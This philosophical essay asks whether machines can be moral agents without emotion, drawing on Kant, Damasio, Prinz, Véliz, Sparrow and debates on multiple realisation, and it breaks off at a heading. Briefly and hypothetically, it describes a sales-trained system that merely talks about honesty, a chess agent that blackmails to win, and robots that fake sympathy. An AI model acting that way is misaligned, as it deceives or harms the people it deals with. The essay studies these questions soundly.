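It is harder to see how the robot would deal with offences its designers hadn't thought of. Someone who hates to see suffering can recognise a new form of cruelty straight away, whereas a robot with a list would need a description of cruelty general enough to cover it. Intelligence alone might not supply one. A review of Nichols's book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes his example of rational Martians whose emotions differ from ours. They would have different norms, which we might find appalling, but Nichols thinks they would not be making any intellectual mistake. A clever machine could likewise understand everything about human suffering and not count it as a reason to act. Someone would have to build or train it to give suffering weight.

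### Emotion and the ability to decide

Suppose a person sincerely judges that she ought to return a lost wallet. Hume thought that reason alone could not move her to return it. Anticipated guilt or pride in her honesty might. May is willing to grant that people need something like emotion for normal moral motivation, but not for moral judgment. The economist Robert Frank has argued that feelings also help people keep commitments that they would gain by breaking.

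The neurologist Antonio Damasio claimed more broadly that people need emotion to decide well about anything. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, the brain links a type of situation with the bodily state that accompanied an earlier outcome, such as a tight stomach after a bad investment. When a similar option comes up, the brain reproduces that state or a faint copy of it, a signal Damasio called a somatic marker. The person feels uneasy about the option before she has worked out why, so she drops it and reasons about the few that remain.

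Damasio's best-known patient was Elliot, a businessman who lost frontal lobe tissue to a brain tumour and the surgery that followed. Nerantzi writes that Elliot became emotionally numb, began taking foolish risks and couldn't settle on a time for a doctor's appointment. Damasio came to think that Elliot reasoned so coldly that he could no longer give different values to different options. That may be right, but frontal lobe damage can harm planning as well as feeling, so we can't tell from one patient which loss caused the problems.

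If Damasio is right, nobody cooperates through cognitive control alone. Ben's calculation leads him to cooperate only because he wants the money, and without any such feeling he might be as unable to decide as Elliot. So people like Ben can't show that morality is possible without any emotion.

A machine would not necessarily be stuck too. A chess program scores each position and abandons unpromising lines without feeling uneasy about them. Damasio allowed that the human brain can sometimes bypass the body and act as if the bodily change had happened. If an internal copy of that change is enough, the signal may only need to rank the options quickly, whether or not anyone feels it. The machine would then need a part that performs the function of an emotion, which could be called an emotion-like motive without claiming that the machine feels anything.

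A machine also need not have a gap between judging and acting, because a designer can make it carry out whichever option it ranks as morally best, without any further motivation. But designers don't always do this. A system might answer every question about honesty correctly because it has learned what people say about honesty, while its training has rewarded it for closing sales. It would then be like a person who knows what she ought to do and doesn't care.

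### The case against empathy

Discussions of unfeeling machines often focus on empathy, which Prinz defines as feeling an emotion that we take another person to have. Although he is a sentimentalist, he doesn't think empathy is necessary for morality. *From ape empathy to human morality?* divides his question into whether people need empathy for moral judgment, for moral development or for moral motivation, and he answers no in each case.

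Prinz bases his argument about judgment on a mismatch between what the person judging feels and what the person affected feels. If Ana helps a stranger, the stranger feels grateful, but an onlooker who approves feels admiration. A pickpocket's victim who hasn't noticed the theft feels nothing about it, but we can still be angry with the thief. On motivation, Prinz cites evidence that empathy makes people help only when helping requires little sacrifice. The psychologist Daniel Batson seemed to have shown otherwise, since some of his participants took electric shocks in place of someone they empathised with. Prinz replies that they may also have expected to feel guilty if they refused and pleased with themselves if they agreed, and that Batson hasn't ruled out the combined effect of these motives.

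Empathy can also lead people to act unfairly. In another of Batson's experiments, participants who empathised with a patient waiting for treatment moved her ahead of people in greater need. Brain-imaging researchers have found that white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to pain in members of their own group. Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, because it makes us care about the few people it falls on and leaves us insensitive to everyone else.

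Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, point out that Prinz can't consistently claim both that empathy is a weak motivator and that it biases what people do. If empathy leads people to let a patient jump the queue, it evidently motivates them. Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy is biased but think that reason can partly correct it. We can remind ourselves that a stranger's pain is as bad as a friend's and then deliberately imagine it, which makes us care more. They add that compassion and concern, which Bloom and Prinz prefer, favour the near and familiar in much the same way. This criticism seems fair, but it shows only that the alternatives share empathy's fault, not that people need empathy to be moral.

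Persson and Savulescu hold that empathising with someone in pain means imagining the pain, which people can do only if they have felt something similar. On this account, a machine that had never felt pain could not empathise with someone in pain. It could only know that the person was suffering, as a con man might without wanting to help. Railton's proposed machine wouldn't need empathy, because it would act on the weight it gave to other people's goals. It could weigh the goals of a million strangers equally, which no human being can do by empathy.

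A machine's lack of empathy is therefore not a decisive objection to its being moral. But Prinz still bases morality on anger, disgust, guilt and admiration, so a machine that lacks these emotions still faces an objection.

### Psychopathic robots and moral appearances

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh used the idea that morality depends on emotion to argue that robots programmed to follow moral rules would be dangerous. He reasoned that robots have no consciousness or feelings, so designers can at most program them to follow rules, and that a person who knew the rules but felt nothing about them would be something like a psychopath. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) repeats the argument and applies it to autonomous military robots, which he thinks would lack true moral capacity unless they were "emotional".

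Coeckelbergh nevertheless suggested in 2010 that a robot could learn to create the appearance of emotion, and that this might be enough for it to take part in our moral dealings as a "quasi-moral" being. People have no direct access to one another's feelings either. We judge them by faces, voices and behaviour, and we treat someone as remorseful if he seems remorseful. Coeckelbergh had already asked, in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), what moral significance the appearance and performance of artificial agents might have.

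Coeckelbergh divides the worry that such a robot would deceive people into three complaints: that it intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't. He rejects the first because present robots have no intentions. Against the second, he notes that we happily respond to characters in films and games, whose feelings are artificial too. He thinks we should ask whether a robot's emotional responses are appropriate to the situation, not whether they are authentic. He expects that people and robots will have to learn what counts as appropriate. Still, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking these complaints for now.

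But many psychopaths are good at displaying emotion convincingly. Nerantzi quotes Jack Abbott, a convicted criminal and diagnosed psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only from words, reading and imagination. She suspects that people fear psychopaths and AI partly because both can fake feelings. If an unfeeling robot is dangerous, teaching it to look sympathetic would make it harder to guard against. Coeckelbergh's suggestion explains how people might come to accept a robot as a moral partner, but not whether they would be right to. That question is more pressing now than in 2010, because language models can easily produce sympathetic words.

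The comparison with psychopaths is also weaker than it looks. A psychopath wants money, power or excitement for himself and has no scruples about taking them from other people, whereas a robot needn't want anything for itself. Nerantzi attributes the danger to agents that pursue a goal efficiently and lack the emotions that would restrain them. Her example is a chess-playing agent that blackmails its opponent if that is the best way to win. This agent is dangerous because winning is all that counts in its decisions. A machine that also gave enough weight to its opponent's interests wouldn't blackmail them, even if it felt just as little.

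Nerantzi shows that philosophers already disagree about whether psychopaths are to blame for what they do, and the same question arises for either machine. Some would excuse psychopaths because they think people without moral emotions can't respond to moral reasons. These philosophers should also excuse an unfeeling machine. Others hold psychopaths responsible because psychopaths can reason about what they are doing and choose to disregard the harm. To excuse a machine that reasons equally well, these philosophers would have to point to something it lacks other than emotion, such as consciousness or the ability to reconsider its own goals.

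## The view that right behaviour is not enough without moral reasons

Philosophers who excuse psychopaths because psychopaths can't respond to moral reasons are relying on the idea that conduct is moral only if the agent does the right thing for the right reason. Many people accept this idea, whatever they think about emotion. Whether responding to reasons requires feeling is a separate question.

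### The honest shopkeeper

In 1785 Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children, because cheating would be bad for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty therefore has no moral worth.

Ben cooperates for the same sort of reason as the shopkeeper. He would defect if he knew the round was the last, just as the shopkeeper might overcharge a tourist about to leave town for good. Calculated cooperation fails Kant's test even if the person never gets a chance to cheat.

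Kant also thought that when people are kind because they are sympathetic by nature and enjoy making others happy, their kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. Sympathy leads to the right act only in suitable circumstances. The philosopher Barbara Herman imagines someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. A person who acts on sympathy alone will want to help, and may therefore help a thief.

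It is harder to say whether Ana passes. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that people deserve praise when they act for the reasons that make the act right, whether or not they have reflected on those reasons. Ana's partner trusted her, which is a good reason not to cheat him. She passes Arpaly's test without any reflection if his trust moves her, but fails if she is really responding to his friendly face.

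The promise-keeper is more likely to pass both tests. He resembles another of Kant's characters, a man cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, who helps them because he ought to. But the promise-keeper passes only if the promise itself is his reason. If he makes himself keep it for fear of what people would say, he is acting from self-interest, like the shopkeeper.

A premise of the argument from people to machines was that cooperation by either route can be moral. Ana, Ben and the promise-keeper can all make the same moves in a long game, so cooperative behaviour may well be multiply realised. But by Kant's standard only the promise-keeper's cooperation has moral worth, so morality has one mechanism and the other two produce only behaviour that looks moral. By Arpaly's standard Ana's cooperation may also have moral worth, in which case morality has at least two mechanisms.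 We can't determine which standard is right from an experiment that records only how often people cooperate.

John Stuart Mill rejected this view. He thought that someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing even if he hopes for a reward, and that the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer. A machine could behave morally in Mill's sense without having any motives, but in Kant's sense it would need reasons of its own. Asking whether a machine could behave morally in Kant's sense is therefore much closer to asking whether it could be a moral agent.

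### Weapons that choose the right targets

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this view to weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They argued in 2015 that using such weapons would be wrong even if, as Simpson (2024) puts it in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, the weapons made moral decisions just as good as ours. Their objection is that a weapon can't act for the right reasons when it decides who lives and dies.

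Purves and his co-authors compare an autonomous weapon to a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He obeys every rule and attacks only legitimate targets, but most of us would still be uneasy about sending him. The weapon has no hatred, but they think it has no good reasons either. Their argument depends on the premise that it can't have the attitudes involved in treating something as a reason.

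The comparison between the racist soldier and a machine is weaker than it looks. We are uneasy about the soldier partly because we expect him to commit murder as soon as he can get away with it, and we don't expect that of a reliable machine.

Purves and his co-authors also argued that machines lack moral judgment, because programs follow instructions and nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. The philosopher John Danaher replied in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that a machine could infer principles from a large set of cases without anyone writing them down. Machine learning has since become the usual way to build capable systems, so the argument by Purves and his co-authors now looks much weaker than it did in 2015.

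In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher also compares a human soldier with a machine. The soldier understands when an attack is justified but picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. The machine can't use moral reasons but picks such a target only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, sending the soldier would mean 150 more wrongful ones. Purves and his co-authors accept that a large enough advantage of this kind could outweigh their objection, while Simpson argues that their case against the weapons is unsound. But a general could send the machine because it makes fewer mistakes and still deny, without contradiction, that it acts morally.

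### Algorithms as moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures giving to charity, protecting vulnerable people and betraying others. She thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in some tasks, such as choosing whom to hire. She concludes that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because neither is sentient. She takes sentience to mean at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

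Véliz believes that a being without feelings can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. Her argument assumes that understanding what it means to hurt someone takes some experience of pain. Suppose a zombie steps off a woman's foot when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has no idea what hurting is like. Similarly, a robot may offer to carry a person's shopping, but the strain on the person's arms only triggers an instruction and is not a reason for the robot. This claim differs from the view that moral judgments consist of emotions, although Véliz thinks that moral emotions may be necessary as well.

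She also argues that a machine without understanding has to rely on proxies. A programmer who wants it not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would eventually meet a case nobody had foreseen.

Some of her examples are out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm can't object to its task. Language models now change their answers in response to arguments and refuse some requests on moral grounds. A moral zombie would do the same, so this behaviour doesn't refute her, but it makes her case depend much more on the premise about sentience.

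### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler (2025) rejects that premise in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler identifies four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that a being could have all of them without conscious experience.

The agent must be able to act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. At least some desires don't need a feeling, since a teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard and feel no longing for it. The agent must also have moral concepts. A being that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks knowing this is enough to know one's obligations.

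The third capacity is responding to moral reasons. Suppose a man can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short route, and choose accordingly. He must also be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. Finally, the agent needs moral understanding. It should be able, for example, to explain in its own words why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to a similar case.

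Semler borrows the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's idea that emotional responses are only one of several mechanisms that can produce moral understanding. If this is right, moral understanding can be multiply realised, and not only the moves in a game. Ana and the promise-keeper could grasp the same moral reason in different ways, and a machine might grasp it in a third.

Véliz accepts that we can sympathise with kinds of pain we haven't felt, as when someone who has never given birth sympathises with a woman in labour, but she thinks we can do this only because we have felt some pain. Semler replies that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. This doesn't settle the matter, because everyone who knows it is wrong has felt pain. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such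 understanding is possible is partly speculative. But Semler also asks why a small amount of experience should make the whole of morality intelligible, and that question is difficult to answer.

Véliz's premise is most plausible for cruelty and less plausible for wrongs that nobody feels. Suppose Ana cheats her partner and he never finds out. He doesn't suffer, so it isn't obvious that a being would need to have felt pain to understand that she betrayed his trust. Véliz could reply that trust matters only to creatures that can suffer, but a being might understand that without being able to suffer itself.

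### Decisions that belong to someone

Sparrow's argument in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) would still apply to a machine with all four capacities. He describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. The father will probably live another decade in poorer health if he gets further treatment, but without it he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists what to do, follows its suggestion, and sleeps well that night.

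Most readers will think Adam has been shallow, though nobody would think so of a man who let an app calculate the cost of his mortgage or asked a mechanic why his car wouldn't start. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Anyone competent could do the mortgage calculation for the man, but any remorse about the father will be Adam's, whoever advised him.

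Sparrow starts from the premise that a moral decision has to be a decision *for* whoever makes it, in the sense that it could blight their life with guilt. He can't see how this could be true of a machine. He also thinks that the weight of moral advice depends on the life of the person who gives it, which is why the same words can be profound from one person and banal on a tea towel. Because a machine has no life of this kind, he thinks it can't be wise or even foolish.

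Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. When Adam can't decide and time is running out, Hal works out that he needs help and offers to advise him. Adam agrees that nobody is better placed to advise him, and accepts that he will have to live with the result. This seems much less shallow, and it shows that consulting a machine needn't be a way of avoiding a decision. It doesn't show that Hal is a moral agent, and Gogoshin admits that Hal may have no values of its own.

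Gogoshin's doubts about remorse weaken Sparrow's case more. Remorse is a punishment for acting badly and helps us do better, and the thought of future guilt often restrains us. People may need remorse for these purposes, but it doesn't follow that every moral being would. Gogoshin adds that most wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness or inattention, not from ignorance of what is right, and that machines might be less prone to these failings. This is a good reply if remorse matters only for its effects. But Sparrow thinks remorse also shows that the decision was really one's own, and better behaviour can't show that.

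Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, warns more generally against "moral gatekeeping", in which a philosopher declares some quality essential to morality and then says that nobody can compute it. He cites Sparrow as an example. The criticism is partly fair, since an engineer can't do much with the demand that a machine have a life that guilt could ruin. But a quality can be essential to morality even if engineers don't know how to build it.

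### Judging machines by practice or by behaviour

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) suggest giving up the theoretical debate about what moral agency requires and whether machines could have it. They would ask instead how far to include artificial systems in the human practices that normally go with moral agency, such as holding one another responsible.

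Suppose a care robot gives its owner a double dose of medicine and he falls ill. His daughter may want compensation, an apology and some assurance that it won't happen again. The manufacturer can pay her and apologise for its own carelessness, but the assurance depends partly on whether the robot can learn from the mistake. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a similar point about military robots, which will sometimes make mistakes and so need to respond appropriately to blame. We could therefore treat a robot as something to correct without including it in the rest of our practice of blame.

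Véliz finds the proposal unsatisfying. She thinks we ask whether machines are moral agents because the answer has practical consequences. If we treat them as agents when they aren't, the people who designed and deployed them may escape blame and become more careless. This is a strong practical argument against blaming robots, but Behdadi and Munthe could accept it, because it is the sort of consideration they want us to discuss and it would still apply if we never settled what moral agency is.

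In 2020, Danaher defended ethical behaviourism, a thesis primarily about moral status, meaning whether we owe a being moral consideration for its own sake. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings we already believe have moral status, we should accept that the robot has it too. His claim is that we have to judge inner states by behaviour, not that they are unimportant.

A newborn baby has moral status but isn't a moral agent, so his conclusion about moral status doesn't automatically apply to agency. Someone could still extend his reasoning to argue that a machine that consistently behaves like a person acting for moral reasons probably has such reasons. But a language model may have learned to talk about moral reasons from human writing without being guided by them. The extended argument is more convincing if it relies on what a machine does when acting well means giving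 something up.

### What would count as evidence

Machines could be tested in the same way as the shopkeeper. To find out whether he is honest for honesty's sake, we would watch how he treats a customer who could never discover the fraud or damage his reputation. Suppose a care robot agrees not to tell its owner's daughter that he missed a dose. Testers could make the missed dose dangerous and see whether the robot changes its decision. They could also stop monitoring the robot, or give it a higher score for telling the daughter. Then they could ask it to explain its decision, and check whether it applies the same explanation when the owner wants to hide his debts.

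Semler should accept good results as evidence, since they would show the robot responding to moral considerations and applying its understanding to new cases. Semler's account also requires beliefs and desires, so evidence about the robot's internal workings would help. A behaviourist about moral reasons would need only good conduct across a wide enough range of situations. Behdadi and Munthe could use the same results to decide what to entrust to the robot, without first deciding whether it was a moral agent.

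Véliz would want evidence that the robot was sentient, and she suspects sentience may require a body. A moral zombie would pass every behavioural test, so passing them couldn't be enough for her. Purves and his co-authors present their objection as true of all future machines, so a long record of good decisions wouldn't persuade them either. They would need evidence that the robot could treat the man's wishes as a reason, though they concede the bare possibility that a machine could match human moral judgment.

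Sparrow sets the most demanding conditions. He thinks no amount of output could remove the doubt about whether a machine's remorse was real. The machine's face and body would also have to express remorse convincingly, and it would have to share our daily lives as another person does. He suspects that if a machine met these conditions, it would no longer be clear that it was a machine. His requirement about the face may be too strict, since people whose faces are paralysed can convince us of their remorse by what they say and do.

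## When two mechanisms count as realising the same morality

A robot that keeps a confidence when nobody is watching does what a trustworthy nurse would do, but it may not have the same morality. The question of what "the same" means arises even between two people. Ana refuses to cheat because cheating feels wrong, and the promise-keeper refuses by making himself keep his word. This is multiple realisation only if they share a capacity and the mechanisms behind it differ in kind. The philosopher Mark Couch treats these as separate claims, so a critic can accept one and reject the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of octopus and primate eyes, which have different pigments and retinas but also differ in the light they respond to and how fast they react, so their functions are similar but not identical.

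### Corkscrews and watches

In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro proposed that two things are different realisations of a kind only if they differ in ways that affect how they do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. But a waiter's corkscrew with one lever works differently from a winged corkscrew with two.

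Shapiro then argued that anyone who claims to have found multiple realisation faces a dilemma. If two things share most of the properties that let them do the job, they don't count as different realisations. If they share few of these properties, there is little to say about both except that they do the job. All mousetraps can catch mice, but Shapiro calls generalisations like this "numbingly dull", and they give scientists no reason to treat mousetraps as a single kind.

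Rosenberg (2001) replied that Shapiro had overlooked where multiple realisation in nature comes from. Kenneth Aizawa has pointed to cases in which several factors together produce a result, and a change in one can make up for a change in another so that the result is exactly the same. Cooperation might work like this. Someone with weak scruples and strong self-control could cheat exactly as rarely as someone with strong scruples and weak self-control.

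Shapiro later worked with Thomas Polger on a stricter test. They explain it with watches in *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post on the Blog of the APA. Two things are different realisations of one kind if they meet four conditions:

1. They belong together under one way of classifying things. A digital watch and an analogue watch are both watches, not toasters.
2. They belong apart under another. A jeweller would repair them differently.
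3. The features that set them apart are among those that make them the same kind of thing. Each watch keeps time by means of the mechanism that distinguishes it from the other.
4. The difference is more than ordinary variation within a kind. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths don't qualify.

An hourglass isn't enough like a watch to count as another realisation of the same kind of thing. Polger and Shapiro also deny that two systems that behave the same way in the same circumstances must have the same psychological function.

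Their test excludes some famous examples. In one, experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, but they were worse than normal ferrets at telling things apart. Levin (2016), reviewing *The Multiple Realization Book*, also reports Polger and Shapiro's point that the ferrets saw well to the extent that their auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cortex.

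### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1997) suspect that multiple realisation looks common because philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. A person and an octopus both get hungry, if hunger means whatever makes an animal look for food. But they look for different foods in different ways. Bechtel and Mundale argue that anyone who counts small differences between the two brains should count these differences too.

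The same criticism applies to cooperation. If we describe Ana and the promise-keeper coarsely, both cooperate and in both something outweighs the temptation to cheat, so they share one capacity and one mechanism. If we describe them finely, she cooperates quickly and gladly while he does so slowly and with some regret, so they differ in capacity as well as mechanism. We get one capacity with two mechanisms only if we describe the conduct coarsely and the mechanism finely.

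This is a useful warning, but it doesn't rule out multiple realisation. A digital and an analogue watch may show the same time to the second, and describing their timekeeping more precisely needn't reveal a difference. Bechtel and Mundale also say that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison. A person choosing a business partner mainly wants to know who would cheat if they could get away with it. A doctor treating patients with brain injuries has more reason to care how each one resists the temptation to cheat.

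### Jade and cooperation

Jaegwon Kim objects that when members of a kind work very differently, evidence about some of them may not support conclusions about the others. His example in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He imagines discovering that every piece of green jade anyone had examined was jadeite. We would then have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. "Jade is green" would be two claims, one about each mineral, and only the claim about jadeite would be well supported.

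Kim thinks the same could be true of pain. Suppose sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. People react this way because of how their brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect the same reaction from Martians with very different brains. He concludes there could be separate theories of human and Martian pain, but no single theory of both.

Similarly, suppose researchers found that people who cooperate keep doing so after a sleepless night. If all the participants were like Ana, we would learn little about the promise-keeper, whose self-control might weaken when he is tired. "Cooperators" might be a category like jade, with different facts holding for people on the emotional route and people on the control route.

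Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, replies that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties we want to predict. Things that evolved, learned or were designed to do the same job often share other properties too. Pens, for example, work in various ways but generally don't dissolve in ink. Other properties are accidental effects of one mechanism. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain from old dental work when their sinuses expanded. We would have little reason to expect the same in a creature whose pain worked differently.

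Block's distinction suggests which facts about cooperators might hold whether they rely on feeling or self-control. People who do well in repeated dealings have probably learned to respond to cheating and to make up afterwards, whichever they rely on. How a sleepless night affects them is more likely to depend on which one they use.

### The act, the pattern and the reasons

Ana, Ben and the promise-keeper may pass or fail these tests depending on whether they are supposed to share a single act, a pattern of behaviour across situations, or the reasons behind that behaviour.

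Suppose all three cooperate in one round of a long game. They make the same move, and the differences between them affect how each comes to make it, as Shapiro requires. But a fourth player who pressed the cooperate button by mistake also made that move. Hardly anything of interest is true of all four, and Ana's move doesn't help predict what Ben will do in the next round. Polger and Shapiro wouldn't infer a shared function from the shared move. Bechtel and Mundale could add that "pressed the cooperate button" is about as coarse as a description of conduct can be. Many mechanisms can therefore produce the same act, but this happens too easily to support a conclusion about morality.

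Over a range of situations, Ben no longer counts as realising the same morality as Ana, because he defects whenever he has no retaliation to fear. The two differ in what they do as well as in how they do it, as octopus and primate eyes do.

The promise-keeper is a better match for Ana. If he has promised to cooperate, he does so in all these situations, as she does. Someone looking for a trustworthy partner would put them in the same category, while a psychologist studying self-control would put them in different ones. Her scruples make her trustworthy, and his self-control makes him trustworthy. They appear to meet Polger and Shapiro's conditions, provided the difference between them is more than ordinary variation. We can also predict that neither will cheat just because it is safe. That is worth knowing, so it answers Shapiro's complaint about dull generalisations and at least part of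 Kim's objection.

He might still give in when he is tired while she doesn't. The two would then be more like the rewired and normal ferrets, because the difference in mechanism would go with a difference in performance. But a perfect match is too much to require, since two warm-hearted people don't behave identically either, and nobody concludes that only one of them can be kind.

Their reasons are harder to compare. Ben's reason is his own profit, so he again differs from the other two. Ana cares about her partner's trust, while the promise-keeper cares about his promise. These reasons are different if we describe them in detail, but in broader terms Ana and the promise-keeper are each responding to a claim that the other player has on them.

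To remove this difference, suppose that Ana has also made a promise and is moved by it. Semler could then say that she and the promise-keeper respond to the same moral reason in two ways. But on Prinz's view, which bases moral judgment on dispositions to feel, Shapiro's dilemma returns. If the promise-keeper is disposed to feel guilty about breaking his word, he resembles Ana in the respect that matters, and if he isn't, he doesn't judge it wrong. Neither case gives us two realisations of moral judgment. We can't use the tests to decide between Semler and Prinz, because we have to know what responding to a moral reason involves before we can apply them.

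Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another. On his good days, the promise-keeper might act for the same reason as Ana but still be less reliable overall. One option is to stop treating morality as a single capacity. Polger and Shapiro regard memory, which exists in animals as different as sea slugs and people, as several related capacities rather than one capacity with many realisations. Splitting morality in the same way would let us say that two people are equally trustworthy without implying that they are equally good at recognising moral reasons.

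### One mechanism with different settings

One could also object that Ana and the promise-keeper use the same mechanism. Perhaps each person has a single valuation system that adds up the considerations for and against each option and picks the option with the highest total. Feelings, rules and expected profits would all be inputs, and people would differ only in how much weight each input gets. Brain-imaging research gives this idea some support.

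The game makes the proposal easy to state. If the stranger is going to cooperate, Ben can gain 2 points now by defecting. Let *e* be the value, in points, of the emotional pull towards cooperating, *k* the weight that self-control puts on a promise, and *f* the future points that retaliation would cost. A player then cooperates when

*e* + *k* + *f* > 2.

Ana, Ben and the promise-keeper all use the same formula with different numbers. Suppose *e* is 3 for Ana and zero for the two men, while *k* is 3 for the promise-keeper and zero for the others. In a single round *f* is zero, so Ana and the promise-keeper cooperate and Ben defects. If there is a 90% chance of another round, and anyone who defects now would lose 3 points in it, *f* is 2.7 and Ben cooperates too.

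On this reading the two groups are like analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths, and they fail the requirement that the difference be more than ordinary variation. The argument from people to machines would lose its premise that emotional bias and cognitive control are different kinds of mechanism. Rilling and colleagues' interpretation of their own results fits this reading quite well. They think that people low in psychopathy are emotionally biased towards cooperating, people high in it are biased towards defecting, and both need effortful control to act against their bias. The two groups would then have the same parts, with the bias pointing in opposite directions.

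Philosophers have had a similar dispute about colour vision. The light-sensitive proteins in the eye vary slightly among people with normal colour vision. Aizawa and Carl Gillett regard this as multiple realisation, whereas Polger and Shapiro see only individual differences. Brain scans don't settle such disputes easily. Bechtel and Mundale point out that researchers average scans from many people and still get clear results, which suggests that human brains have a lot in common. Carrie Figdor replies that scans often show different areas active in different people doing the same task, and sometimes in one person repeating it.

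Different mechanisms can also feed into a shared final step. A shop adds its cash and card payments into one total, but a power cut may stop the card payments without affecting the cash. If doing a hard memory task at the same time made the promise-keeper cheat more but left Ana as honest as before, this would suggest that *e* and *k* come from different processes, even if one system adds them up. We could then say that people have one valuation mechanism with at least two sources of input. The separate processes would help explain what would make Ana or the promise-keeper cheat. The shared system matters more for the argument about machines, because every human example includes it.

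### From human control to control without emotion

To control himself, the promise-keeper has to notice that he is tempted, care enough about his promise to resist, and go on caring while he resists. He may dislike his partner and still dread being the sort of man who breaks his word. So his case shows only that someone can cooperate without warmth towards a partner.

Some cars have a manual gearbox and others an automatic one. Comparing them shows that a car doesn't need a clutch pedal, but not that it can run without petrol, because both burn petrol. Electric cars do run without it, but to show that this was possible, somebody had to build a motor that did the engine's job.

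The argument from people to machines has the same gap. Suppose that the emotional route needs valuation and scruples, and the control route needs valuation and effort. Since both routes lead to cooperation, neither scruples nor effort is necessary for it. But valuation may still be necessary, and human valuation may involve feeling. A machine with no feelings would therefore lack something the promise-keeper may depend on, rather than take his route in a different material.

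Davenport argues for the conclusion more directly, from the premise that thinking is computation. This argument doesn't depend on humans having two routes to morality. But a system equivalent to a human mind would presumably include whatever computations make up human emotion, so the premise supports the possibility of a moral machine with a counterpart of our emotions much better than the possibility of one without.

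As Polger and Shapiro insist in *Evidence and Modality*, we need evidence for claims about what could realise a psychological state, not only for claims about what does. They think that if nobody has found an actual case of multiple realisation, it should be harder, not easier, to show that one is possible. They are also dismissive of arguments from science fiction. Levin quotes their remark that "stories about Commander Data are not data", a reference to the android in *Star Trek*.

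Polger and Shapiro also object to assuming that a machine with a mind like ours would differ from our brains in the ways that matter. Levin answers that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to brains, the standard of similarity is so loose that we may as well call this multiple realisation. It is similarly unclear whether a moral machine would share our mechanisms. Suppose one of its parts ranks its options and makes it keep its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. Described abstractly, this part could count as the same valuation mechanism that people have. The machine would then have an emotion-like motive, and it would be an example of morality without emotion only if emotions have to be felt.

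The argument needs an extra premise to close the gap:

**Whatever feeling contributes to human self-control, it contributes by doing a job, and something that feels nothing could do that job well enough.**

Moral behaviour includes setting a goal, ranking the options and sticking to the goal when another option offers a greater reward. A mechanism has to do this well enough across a wide range of situations, including ones where nobody would catch the machine cheating. Block gives a reason not to assume that very different mechanisms can do this. He notes that the laws of nature limit what can do a complicated job, which is why teacups think and talk only in Disney films. There may be many ways to build a reliable promise-keeper, or every workable design may need something very like an emotion. Engineers can investigate this by building machines with and without such a mechanism and testing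 them.

The premise supports moral agency only if it also covers responding to moral reasons. Semler would accept this extension, but Véliz would deny that a promise could matter to a robot that felt nothing, no matter how many promises it had kept.

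## Where emotion and calculation give the same behaviour and where they part

In a long game Ana, Ben and the promise-keeper all cooperate, but in a single round Ben cheats. We can use the points in the Prisoner's Dilemma to calculate where Ben's behaviour starts to differ from Ana's. They also help explain why someone who wants to cooperate for selfish reasons might still need a conscience to do so.

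The four payoffs have standard names and letters: the temptation to defect (*T* = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (*R* = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (*P* = 1) and the sucker's payoff (*S* = 0). We assume that players cooperate when both options are worth the same to them.

### Guilt in a single round

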